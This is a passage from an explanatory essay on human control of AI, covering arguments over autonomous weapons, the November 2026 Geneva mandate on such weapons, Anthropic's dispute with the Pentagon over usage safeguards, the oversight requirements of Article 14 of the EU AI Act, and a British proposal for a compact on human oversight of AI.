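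Defenders of the weapons reply that soldiers apply these laws badly too, particularly when they are frightened, exhausted or angry. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. Another reply is that the law binds people, so the machine doesn't have to apply it. A commander can judge proportionality herself and then send the weapon only where her judgement will hold, such as a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. This reply is right, but it justifies only tightly limited missions.

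The dignity argument is that a machine wrongs the person it kills, even if the killing is lawful, because it can't appreciate what it means to take a life and so treats the person as an object. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a human should make any decision to take a life.

An obvious reply is that an artillery shell cannot appreciate anything either, and the gunner who fires it from thirty kilometres away never sees who it kills. Dying that way is not obviously more dignified. Campaigners could answer that the gunner at least had the chance to think about the killing. This difference is real but fairly small, and most civilians would probably trade it for a lower chance of being killed. Enemy soldiers might not get that lower risk in return. The dignity argument is also irrelevant to weapons that shoot down missiles. At best,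 it supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which Human Rights Watch wants.

The third argument is that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, made this argument to the UN experts in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), and Sparrow's argument against killer robots is the philosophical version. The reply is that the law already assigns responsibility. Under the December 2025 draft, states and individuals remain accountable for their decisions about these weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But such a rule can't make it fair to blame a commander who had excellent reasons to trust the weapon.

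Suppose that engineers build a weapon that applies the laws of war better than the best soldiers, and that years of testing confirm it. The first argument would then count against requiring a human decision, because that requirement would cause more civilian deaths. The dignity argument would still hold, since it never depended on how many mistakes machines make, but it would have to justify those extra deaths. It would fail if machines came to understand the value of a life, but that is a different kind of improvement. The accountability argument would apply to fewer wrongful deaths, but a larger share of them would be nobody's fault, because it would be more reasonable to trust the weapon.

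Campaigners who rely mainly on the first argument are therefore counting on AI progress to stall, which it has not done since 2013. The argument from fallibility would serve them better, because it justifies keeping the ability to recall even an excellent weapon as long as nobody can verify how it will behave outside testing.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The treaty's parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. The International Committee of the Red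 Cross wanted rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers these weapons. Turkey had told the experts in September that their work shouldn't become the basis for a binding instrument.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank over the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so this is one side's account. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb and the prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed part of this to AFP, saying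 that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

The mandate adopted on 21 November gives the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, on whether to view the outcome positively or negatively.

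The change of verb probably matters less than the consensus rule. Even if Russia had accepted "negotiate", it could still have blocked whatever the negotiators produced. States that want a ban could write their own treaty outside the CCW, as others did with landmines in 1997. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would mostly bind countries that weren't planning to build many.

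### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also insist on human control by restricting what customers do with its products. Anthropic had safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed the safeguards.

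These included designating the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes two conflicting court rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

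The dispute was over which humans should have control. An army has reason to worry about a supplier that could interfere with its software during an operation. Anthropic, however, wanted the power to refuse certain uses, which is less dangerous than the power to choose targets. "Any lawful use" limits little while the law doesn't define how much human control a weapon needs. A contract is a weak substitute for such a law, because the Pentagon can buy from a company with fewer scruples.

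### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a much more detailed requirement, but it exempts military systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" civilian systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers must build oversight measures into the system where feasible, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both.

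As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

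When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires customers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

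Article 14 requires more than a human presence. The manager who signs off a hiring program's list but can't examine the scores would not satisfy it. But if her employer buys a better program, trains her for a day and gives her a button to reject any ranking, she has everything Article 14 lists. The provider has then met the article's requirements, even if she approves all 400 rankings that month without reading them.

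The article requires that people be able to control a system, but not that they actually do so. Knowing about automation bias is also far from being able to resist it, since supervisors tend to be poor at catching a machine's mistakes. The word "effectively" may let regulators ask for more, such as testing overseers with planted errors. These tests are harder to design for hiring than for reading medical scans, because people disagree about who the best candidate was, but a planted error could be a score attached to the wrong applicant.

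By the same test, the UN text is weaker. It calls for control, but the drafters removed the provision that a person look at each target chosen by AI. The American directive calls for weapons that leave room for human judgment, and lets officials decide how much.

### Britain's proposal

In a speech on 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

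Britain had been more cautious about weapons. When states discussed the experts' report in September, the British delegate asked for a mandate that could "command broad support", according to the United Nations transcript, and didn't call for binding rules.

The question Article 36 raised in 2013 also applies to the new proposal. "Always" has to allow for control that people exercise beforehand, when they design a system or decide where to use it. Requiring control at every moment would rule out airbags and the automatic systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The compact will then have to specify how far in advance people may exercise control, and what the people in charge must still be able to see and stop.
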